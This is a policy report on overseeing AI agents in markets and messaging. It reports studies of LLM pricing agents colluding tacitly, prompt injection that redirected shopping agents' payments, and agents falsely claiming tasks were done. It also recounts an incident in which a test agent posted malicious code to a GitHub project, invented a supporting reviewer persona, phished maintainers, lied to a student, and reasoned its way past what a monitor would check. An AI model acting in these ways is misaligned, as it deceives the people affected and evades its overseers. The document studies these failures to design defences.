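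*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who can set rules for all the agents involved. A firm can govern every agent it runs itself. In a shared marketplace, firms agree on common rules but can't control each other's agents, and on the open internet there is no central authority. A firm's safety therefore depends more on controls run by others when its agents operate in a shared marketplace, and still more when they operate on the open internet.

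### Mistakes that do not cancel out

A buyer's agent will sometimes misjudge what its principal wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain when a market can absorb such mistakes. Each buyer has to be too small to move the price much, and the mistakes have to be independent and average out to zero. If many agents err in the same direction, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

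Suppose 100 firms each need 400 bearings a month, and each firm's agent typically orders about 40 too many or too few. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the total is typically off by about 400 bearings out of 40,000, or 1 percent. If all the agents run on one model and make the same misjudgement, the total is off by 4,000, or 10 percent. In both cases, each firm sees an error of 10 percent in its own order and may well tolerate it.

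Copies of one model can behave almost identically. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated markets in which language models set prices. All 220 sellers that used Google's model set an opening price of exactly 3.00, and all 220 that used Anthropic's opened at exactly 2.50. The sellers had the same instructions, so real firms' agents would probably differ more. But a firm that tested only its own agent couldn't know that its rivals' agents would make the same move.

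### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion. In Lee's market, each of four sellers has a cost of 1.00 per unit. If each sets the price that is best for itself given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33, the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned all four would charge 2.05, and each seller would then earn 0.20 per period instead of 0.08.

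A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. But if the others match the cut, each seller earns about 0.12, and two periods at that level cost the first seller more than it gained from the cut. A seller that expects its rivals to follow therefore has a reason to keep its price at 2.05.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would keep prices high without instructions to do so. Two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 periods, and the researchers repeated this 42 times. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't communicate with each other. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

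Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect. In half the runs, the instructions included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and in the other half, a note that lower prices usually sell more. Prices were too high in both halves, but the profitability reminder led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

Fish and colleagues also rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup, while a sentence about undercutting rivals lowered the price by about the same amount. Avoiding price wars therefore accounts for some of the high prices, though the measured effect is small.

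Fish and colleagues report in their August 2026 revision that the results hold for GPT-5.2 as well as the older GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. A merchant who relied on that answer could use GPT-4 in good faith and still end up colluding.

### Markets with several models

Most of this research gives every seller the same model, which is unrealistic. In September 2026, Lee used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with their reasoning turned off or as low as possible. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods. The collusion index is

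Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ),

where *π* is the sellers' average profit, *π*ᴺ their profit at the competitive price and *π*ᴹ their profit at the monopoly price. It is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

| Models behind the four sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Google | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Anthropic | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
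| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four OpenAI | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Google, two Anthropic | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Google, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Anthropic, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

A low index can result from high prices as well as low ones. In most of the OpenAI markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sellers and customers. A supervisor who looked only at profits would mistake these markets for competitive ones.

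Mixing models didn't reliably help customers either. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others, a gap that chance could explain. Google's model sets the highest opening price and mostly stops changing it after about 30 periods, so markets that contain it tend to stay at a high price. The evidence for any single mixture is weak once Lee corrects for testing seven of them. The market with one of each model gives the clearest sign that variety can lower prices.

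When Google's and DeepSeek's models sold in the same market, the Google sellers kept prices up, but the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less on average and took more of the profit. A supervisor who looks for the price leader would therefore find the firm that gained less from the high price.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. When agents valued future profit highly, prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Coordination broke down when a language model faced Q-learning, an older kind of algorithm that learns prices by trial and error. However, Lee's four Anthropic sellers charged more than 40 percent above the competitive level, so four sellers are not always enough to protect customers. The two studies used different set-ups, and neither can establish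 how many sellers would be enough in a real market.

The best evidence from real markets predates language models. Lee, like Hadfield and Koh, cites a study of German petrol stations after pricing software arrived in 2017. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

### Why parallel prices are not proof

Suppose a supervisor records three suppliers' prices for the same bearing over five weeks. The last two columns give two possible histories of the suppliers' costs.

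| Week | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C | Cost per bearing if steel got dearer | Cost per bearing if steel did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.50 | $11.50 | $11.55 | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| 2 | $11.50 | $11.50 | $11.55 | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| 3 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $12.55 | $10.50 | $9.50 |
| 4 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $12.55 | $10.50 | $9.50 |
| 5 | $13.00 | $13.00 | $13.05 | $11.00 | $9.50 |

If steel became more expensive, suppliers A and B earned $2.00 a bearing throughout and passed on their costs. If it didn't, their margin rose from $2.00 to $3.50, which needs an explanation. Even then, demand may have jumped, or all three suppliers may have bought the same faulty forecast. The prices are identical in every case, so the supervisor needs other information to tell the cases apart.

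This problem occurred in Lee's experiment. In half of the DeepSeek markets, sellers undercut each other a cent at a time until they were near the competitive price, while in the other half prices settled well above it. In both cases, the four sellers typically charged the same price to the cent.

Whether the agents colluded can't be determined from their own notes. In both halves, DeepSeek's agents described the outcome as tacit collusion, even though they competed in one of them. Words such as "collusion" appeared in 34 percent of their notes across all markets but in 0.1 percent of the OpenAI agents' notes, although the OpenAI agents often charged more than a monopolist would. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, 239 of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

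More sophisticated reading of models' stated reasoning also has limits. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the stated reasoning of nine models with their pricing. The most collusive model accurately stated its intention to cooperate but misdescribed how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions still priced above the competitive level. Reading the reasoning may therefore add evidence, but Lee and Park conclude that it can't serve as a safeguard on its own.

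A supervisor might instead look for retaliation, since fear of it can hold prices up, but would probably miss the most collusive markets in Lee's study. Once prices had settled in that study, Google's and Anthropic's models answered a new price cut with one of their own only about a fifth of the time. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4 agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did.

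Supervisors can test software in a way they can't test human sellers. They could restore a pricing agent to a recorded moment, lower its costs or a rival's price, and rerun it many times, much as Fish and colleagues did. If the agent keeps its price at $13.00 when steel gets cheaper, the cost of steel becomes a less convincing explanation for that price. Supervisors would need the seller's logs and the exact model version, which the model's host may have retired.

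### Sellers that exploit buyers' agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes a simulated market built to study how agents choose. Customers' agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, ask questions, compare proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. A customer gained a fixed value minus the price if the order included everything requested, but lost the whole price if any required item or feature was missing.

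When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. With ordinary search, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they had found.

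Response speed had an even larger effect. Agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and seldom chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in one test. These rates don't measure how much money customers lost by not waiting. A supplier's agent could win the pump maker's order by quoting $4,900 in half a second, even if a $4,600 quote would have arrived a minute later.

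Businesses also tried fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injection (hidden instructions to the agent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may compare offers more thoroughly. But the simulated businesses didn't learn from one sale to the next, whereas real sellers would keep adjusting their wording until something worked. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit shopping agents' biases, again without an agreement. Microsoft's simulator is open source, so a marketplace operator could rerun the tests on the models its customers use now.

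### Losing a bargain without noticing

An honest seller with a stronger agent may also get a better deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees each had $100 to spend. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled in Slack for a week without consulting them. In the one run that led to real exchanges, the agents made 186 deals for goods such as a snowboard, worth just over $4,000 in total.

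That run used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, for everyone. In two of the three parallel runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

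Hardly any participants could tell the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented by each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

The participants were colleagues who volunteered, the sums were small, and Anthropic was studying its own models. Strangers with more at stake might examine their deals more closely. Still, the result suggests that complaints may be a poor measure of harm, because a small firm that overpays by 12 percent on every order may never complain.

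### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Suppose a supplier's agent wrongly reports that it has shipped 400 bearings. The purchasing agent promises a customer its pumps by Friday, and the customer's agent books a crew to install them. Every agent after the first has acted sensibly on the message it received. If each of five agents in a chain passes on correct information 98 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, about 10 percent of chains will contain an error.

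Agents sometimes give false reports about their own work. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with agents, and trying to mislead them, in a live laboratory where the agents had email, chat accounts, files and persistent memory. In several cases an agent said it had finished a task when the state of the system showed it had not. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another.

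The study presents eleven cases found by people who were partly looking for failures. The cases show that such failures can happen to agents with ordinary tools, but not how often a purchasing agent would acquire bad behavior from a supplier's agent.

Authorisation also becomes unclear in a chain, because each firm approved only its own agent's step and nobody approved the combination. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents could acquire abilities that no single agent has and no principal authorised. They also list oversight failures, such as agents exchanging messages that people can no longer understand, or events moving too fast for the people meant to intervene. The pump maker can at least check a supplier's claim against another source, such as the haulier's tracking record, before it promises anything to a customer.

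### What a market supervisor would measure

The supervisor could be a regulator or the operator of an online marketplace. Neither would see much of the relevant information by default.

| Measure | Data required | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price dispersion: how much sellers' prices for one item differ | Prices paid, including discounts and delivery | The marketplace operator; for private quotes, each buyer | It is low under both fierce competition and collusion |
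| Synchronised moves: how often sellers change prices together | Prices with exact times, and sellers' costs | The operator for prices, each seller for its costs | Sellers may share a cost or a forecast |
| Concentration by underlying model | The model version behind each seller, and sales | Hosts for the models, the operator for sales | Some models compete hard even against copies of themselves |
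| Refusal rate: the share of offers that agents reject | Rejected offers, with reasons | The operator, if agents negotiate on its platform; otherwise each deployer | Agents may reject fraud as well as honest newcomers |
| Complaint rate per thousand deals | Complaints matched to deals and agents | The operator, the firms and consumer bodies | People who don't notice a loss don't complain |

Concentration by model can differ greatly from concentration by firm. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results, so a sum of 1 means one firm has the whole market. If four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of sales, the sum is 0.30. If the three largest use the same model, that model sets prices for 90 percent of sales, and the sum by model is 0.82.

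The supervisor can use that figure to choose which markets to examine, but not to predict how high prices will be. Four DeepSeek sellers would score 1 for concentration but charge fairly low prices in Lee's market, while an even mix of Google's and Anthropic's models would score 0.5 and charge about as much as a monopolist. The supervisor also needs to know which models are involved and to retest when a supplier changes one. Identifiers that link an agent to its model would make this much easier.

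Collecting the data creates a risk of collusion, because sellers' agents could more easily settle on a common price if every seller could see its rivals' costs and discounts. The supervisor should therefore receive the details confidentially and publish only totals, after a delay. For quotes sent by email, a regulator would first have to ask many buyers like the pump maker for their records, since no single company has all the quotes.

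### Test markets, pauses and limits

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that safeguards have to be in place before agents start trading, because agents trade quickly and measurement takes time. It describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. The economy's "permeability" is the degree to which it and the outside world affect each other. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building sealed or partly sealed markets of this kind, with audits, reputation systems and oversight, because a group of agents may together be far more capable than any of its members.

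A fully sealed market is safe for outsiders, but a company cannot use it to buy bearings. Project Deal was close to a partly sealed market, since the budgets were small and only one of four runs led to real trades. A marketplace could test pricing agents in the same way, with copies of real orders and no deliveries. But Lee's results suggest that a test is informative only for the mix of models it includes, so the operator would have to repeat it whenever a large seller switched models. If sellers had to pay for each test, the cost would burden small suppliers most.

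A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices or volumes move too fast, as on stock exchanges. It would suit the failure in which 100 agents reorder the same part within an hour. It would not stop the five-week price rise described above, because prices rose by 13 percent in total but by less than 9 percent in any one week, so a breaker set at 10 percent a week would never trip. One set much lower would also stop trade whenever steel really did become more expensive, and a pump maker that was out of stock would have to wait.

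Rate limits have less obvious effects. If sellers may change a price only once a day, price cuts are delayed along with increases, but rivals also take longer to match a cut, which makes cutting more attractive. With Lee's figures, a seller that drops to 1.50 gains 0.14 per period until the others respond, so a ten-period delay would earn it 1.4. Lee also cites earlier research in which faster pricing technology at some firms raised prices at all firms. Sellers in both Lee's experiment and Fish and colleagues' could change their prices in every period, so neither experiment can show whether language models would take advantage of a delay to cut prices.

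A short delay on quotes looks more promising. The marketplace could hold all proposals for one minute and deliver them together in random order, so a half-second reply brings no advantage. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the better models chose almost evenly among identical businesses in a list, which suggests that they can handle offers that arrive together. The wait would barely inconvenience the pump maker, and it would give a small supplier with slower software a fair chance. The pump maker can also impose the delay itself by having its ordering system reject any order placed before all three quotes arrive or a deadline passes.

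Graded access gives a new agent low limits and raises them as it builds a record. If a marketplace capped newcomers at $500 an order until they had completed 50 orders without a serious fault, a faulty or dishonest agent could do less damage. But no newcomer could bid for the pump maker's $4,600 order, and the established suppliers would face less competition for months. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers and 3 percent above it with five. Shutting out two honest suppliers could therefore cost buyers more than the faults the cap prevents. The operator could let newcomers take larger orders sooner if buyers paid only after the goods arrived.

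## Overseeing agents that communicate with people

The purchasing manager can compare a supplier's price with two others, but she has no similar check on most of the agent-written messages she reads, such as a supplier's excuse for a late delivery or a glowing review on a trade forum. To judge such a message, she needs to know who is responsible for it and who will correct it if it is wrong. Both depend on the agent's role.

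| Role | Example | Who is speaking | Who can correct the message | What the recipient should know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts for a person | The agent drafts a complaint about late bearings; the manager edits and sends it | The manager | The manager, before and after sending | Usually nothing extra |
| Writes in a person's name | The agent answers suppliers from her address while she counts stock | The firm, under her name | The manager, but only if she reads what went out | That an agent wrote it and she may not have read it |
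| Appears as a colleague | "Robin, Purchasing" has a mailbox and tells staff when deliveries are due | The firm | The agent's supervisor | That Robin is an agent, what it may promise and who supervises it |
| Takes part in a public forum | An account recommends a brand of bearing to engineers | Whoever runs the account | The account's owner or the forum's operator | That it is an agent, whose it is, and which other accounts the owner runs |

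The two roles differ in whether the manager read the message. A manager who clicks "send" on forty drafts an hour has in practice moved from the first role to the second. Both kinds of message arrive from the same address, so the supplier can't tell them apart unless she or her firm explains which kind it is.

### Agents with a name and a job title

Some employers give agents human names, email addresses and places on the organisational chart, and call them colleagues who have completed onboarding. A commentary in National Law Review warns that staff will ask such agents about matters like medical leave. Suppose a warehouse worker asks an agent called Robin for Friday off to take her father to hospital, and Robin agrees by email. The email has a company signature and looks like one from a human manager. The commentary raises the legal question of whether such an email commits the employer.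 Whether or not it does, the worker has a problem if nobody has arranged cover for her shift.

The commentary recommends telling staff what the agent is not authorised to do. It also holds the employee who deployed the agent for a task responsible for the result, even if the agent sits above that employee in the organisation chart. This seems too simple, because if the director chose the agent's name, title and mailbox, the employee had no say in the features that misled the worker. Blaming her would then create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. Calling the agent "Purchasing assistant (automated)" would avoid much of the confusion with no downside.

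### Persuasion and the limits of disclosure

A label is the most obvious protection for recipients. Its value depends partly on how persuasive agents are in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this in four experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers work mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

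In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000, but the randomly recruited workers could earn only a £10 bonus. The debaters also chose the topics and researched them in advance.

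| Human persuaders | Change they produced, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

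In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so warmth in a message isn't a reliable sign that a person wrote it.

The AI system's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong their partner's arguments were both fell by about 12 points out of 100, and they felt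 somewhat less understood. But they rated the slower system 7.5 points more human-like, so a forum that slowed agents down without labelling them would make them less persuasive but harder to recognise as AI.

These experiments can't show directly whether a label would have helped, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human or ask them to guess. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Their own data suggest one reason not to expect much from a label. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. A person who knows that a supplier's agent wrote the 37 claims in front of her still has to work out which are false.

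These results apply only partly to workplaces. The participants were paid to talk to strangers, and the effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. But a supplier's agent may write to the same manager every week, and the experiments didn't test such repeated contact. They also didn't test how trust between two colleagues changes when one discovers that an agent wrote the other's condolences.

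Disclosure therefore does not protect people enough against persuasion. It is still useful because recipients who know they are dealing with an agent can ask for a human, keep a copy of what the agent promised, or decide not to reply.

### Moltbook and the hidden owner

On a public forum, even a truthful "agent" label doesn't show whose idea a message was. This mattered on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, where only agents were supposed to post and people could watch. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion and issued manifestos against humanity, and people shared screenshots as evidence of machines acting on their own.

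An owner can tell a Moltbook agent what to post, or write files that set its personality, beliefs and posting rules and then leave it alone. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the result to a programmable persona. One owner interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) had an agent that described its instructions as "a direction and a lens, not a script". Observers can't check this description against the files, which are on the owner's own system and, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes, aren't accessible from Moltbook. For a time, humans could also post as any agent because the site's database was unsecured. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

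Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing. The software behind these agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. An owner who prompts it on a whim breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

CoV = *s* / *m*,

where *m* is the average gap between an agent's posts and *s* the standard deviation of those gaps. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3.

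Li counted a score below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced, and 29.9 percent in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Li checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Owners who were actively steering an agent should have noticed first, and 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This gives the method some support, but the shutdown could also distort the measure. If the long gap were included, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would score 1.4 over 20 regular gaps and the 44-hour one, and would count as human-influenced.

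Two other signals, promotional language in the posts and the profile of the owner's Twitter account, also had no significant association with timing. Li concludes that the signals capture different dimensions of human involvement, but some of them may not capture it at all. Timing can't reveal an owner who writes "argue that humans are obsolete" into the personality file and then lets the schedule run. The 15.3 percent are best read as agents that nobody seemed to be prompting from post to post, though someone may still have directed them.

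Researchers have made different assumptions about human involvement on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as an agent with no human in the loop, while *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not verify this. Readers of findings about how "agents" behave on the site should first check for that assumption.

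Coordination among accounts was easier to detect than autonomy. Four accounts, acting within fractions of a second of one another, had produced about 32 percent of all comments. The platform's operator could intervene without knowing whether a person or a program had written any given comment, and the four accounts' share then fell to 0.5 percent.

### The agent that invented a reviewer

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen of the actions involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

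In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. Open-source projects accept contributions from strangers, and a maintainer decides which to include. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters report, identifies the project as myNetwork, a network scanning program, and describes how Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the proposal and posted a warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless. It then used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany called Lena Brandt, to agree with itself and press the maintainer to accept the change. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent also emailed the project's maintainers under invented names.

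| Party | What it could see at the time | What it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | The code, the public comments and the emails | That one agent was behind all the supporters |
| Demir | The code and the public comments | The same, and the emails |
| GitHub | Both accounts' activity on its own site | The emails, the agent's task and its reasoning |
| AISI | The agent's full transcript, a summary of its reasoning and its network traffic | Somebody reading them as the agent worked |

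Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about the code, and when Claude confirmed his suspicion, he did not back down. The maintainer then rejected the change. Demir was right about the code, but he had mistaken its author, an AI agent, for a human because, he told Reuters, "it was clearly lying to me".

AISI had by far the best view of the agent's activity but was the last to use it. The transcript included a plan to post the second account's comment a few minutes after the first so that it would look independent, according to extracts from the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. Anyone reading that plan would have understood at once that the comments weren't independent, which the maintainer couldn't tell. But AISI had no monitoring built to follow the test live. On 28 July, up to three days after the unsanctioned activity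 began, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then told GitHub, helped it remove what the agent had left behind, and contacted the people affected. GitHub has suspended the false accounts.

Live monitoring might also have had trouble with some of the agent's reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats of the test, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted "these people aren't real" as an explanation would have let the messages go out.

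In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to calling this "going rogue" because people had built and equipped the agents to hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more concerned because agents from several developers keep choosing methods that nobody authorised. Both have a point. The test conditions were far from those of an ordinary firm's purchasing agent with a mandate and a filtered mailbox, so 10 runs out of 122 are weak evidence of how often such an agent would invent a customer. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so a firm can't assume that an agent will stay honest just because its task doesn't require lying.

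### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Where it helps | In the GitHub case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on messages | Agents with honest deployers | Useless, since the agent was posing as people | Singles out people who write with assistance |
| Named human contact | Mistakes by agents that write in a person's name or appear as colleagues | An invented person could have served as the contact | Staff have to answer |
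| Limits on unsolicited contact | Mass messages and approaches to strangers | Could have stopped the emails and comments, had AISI enforced them | Also blocks honest newcomers |
| Platform detection | One owner behind many accounts | Might have linked the two accounts earlier | Data collection and false accusations |
| A way to complain | Harm that nobody foresaw | Demir had only the public thread | Somebody has to investigate |

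A label and a human contact both depend on the deployer's cooperation and on the agent using the channels the deployer gave it. A firm can label every email from Robin's mailbox, but the label won't appear on messages from an account the agent opens for itself. The firm should therefore use controls outside the model to prevent its agents from creating accounts or writing to people who aren't on an approved list. The recipient should be able to reach the human contact independently, for instance through the switchboard number on the firm's website.

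Limits on unsolicited messages work best if they apply to each owner rather than each account. A forum that allowed every account five messages a day to strangers would allow 440 to someone with 88 agents, roughly the average per owner on Moltbook. To apply the limit per owner, the forum's operators have to identify which accounts belong together, which they can do through verified identities or coordinated behaviour.

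Detecting agents from their prose is much less promising. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments a day from people and 500 from undisclosed agents, and a detector catches 80 percent of the agents' comments while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the people's. It flags 400 comments correctly and 200 wrongly, so a third of its flags are wrong. In private email, where undisclosed agents might send only 50 messages for every 10,000 from people, five out of six flags from the same detector would be wrong. The email provider would also have to scan everyone's messages.

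Better detectors wouldn't solve the problem, because whether AI generated the text is the wrong test for disclosure. An employee with a motor impairment might dictate six words, have an agent turn them into a full email, and then read and approve it. A detector could correctly identify the text as AI-generated, yet she is as much its author as the purchasing manager is of an edited draft. If her employer labelled all such messages, the labels would reveal something about her health to every recipient, and some might take her less seriously. The duty to disclose should depend on whether a person read and approved the message. Under that rule, the replies that the manager never saw would be labelled and her emails would not.

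Nobody outside the firm can verify that distinction from a single email, which is probably acceptable in private correspondence. Public forums can reasonably ask for more verification, because one owner with several accounts can make a single opinion look like a consensus. A forum can check whether accounts are coordinating without judging anyone's writing style, and it should let an accused user respond before suspending her.

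The complaint route matters most where the other remedies have failed. Demir couldn't complain to AISI because he didn't know it was involved. He needed a button on GitHub that sent his warning to someone who could compare the two accounts and, if they belonged to an agent, find its operator. Such a route would also have to guard against false complaints from agents, since an agent that can invent a reviewer can also invent twenty people to complain about an honest student.

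## Incentives for trustworthy conduct

Even a justified complaint against an AI agent changes little unless it has consequences for someone. An employee who cheats risks losing a bonus, a job and a good reputation, but an AI purchasing agent has no bonus or job to lose and no savings for a court to seize. A penalty therefore has to fall on the people and companies behind the agent or change the software directly.

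Economists use the term moral hazard for the risk that a party whose conduct nobody can observe may serve itself at another's expense. A human buyer whose director sees only the final price might take the first quote to save effort instead of comparing several. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers could design agents that never shirk, which would remove this reason for watching them. But they add that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising. Even if the agent never shirks, the director still can't tell from the price alone whether it compared the quotes.

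### Whom a penalty can reach

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual rewards and penalties will work on software. He quotes the lawyers Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A developer could program an agent to value money of its own, but Kolt notes that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. For example, a purchasing agent with its own bank account would have a reason to take a supplier's bribe.

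Kolt also distinguishes motive from competence. Fining the pump maker's agent for its duplicate order would not have corrected the stock data that led to it. Fining the agent's vendor might have helped, because the vendor employs people who can make the agent check for open orders.

| Target | Reward or penalty | How it could improve conduct | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lost customers, refunds, damages | It tests and repairs the agent | The harm falls on outsiders who buy nothing from it |
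| Deployer | Lost contracts, higher insurance premiums | It narrows permissions and pays for monitoring | It has too few assets to pay for the harm |
| Principal | The cost of bad orders | It gives clearer instructions | It never learns what the agent did |
| Agent, through training | Higher scores for honest conduct | Training makes such conduct more likely | The agent learns to satisfy the score |
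| Agent, through instructions | A notice that fines reduce the profit it must maximise | The agent includes the fine in its plans | It misreads or ignores the notice |
| Agent, through access | Suspension or lower limits | It can't repeat the act | Its owner starts another copy under a new name |

The developer may have a conflict of interest even if the agent has none. For example, a developer that earned a commission from supplier B could train the agent to favour B. Kolt discusses a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent has to justify how its actions serve the user. The pump maker could require an explanation whenever the agent rejects the cheapest quote.

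Hadfield and Koh consider letting agents own assets that a court could seize. This would help a supplier collect damages, but it wouldn't make the agent more careful. Whoever funded the agent's account would bear the loss, and so would have a reason to supervise the agent.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a supplier can earn an extra $2,000 by shipping cheap bearings and charging for better ones. Cheating is unprofitable when

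*q* × *F* ≥ *g*,

where *q* is the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain. If the pump maker detects 5 percent of such cheats, the penalty must reach $40,000. If the supplier has only $20,000 that a court can recover, a larger fine on paper adds nothing, and detection has to rise to 10 percent.

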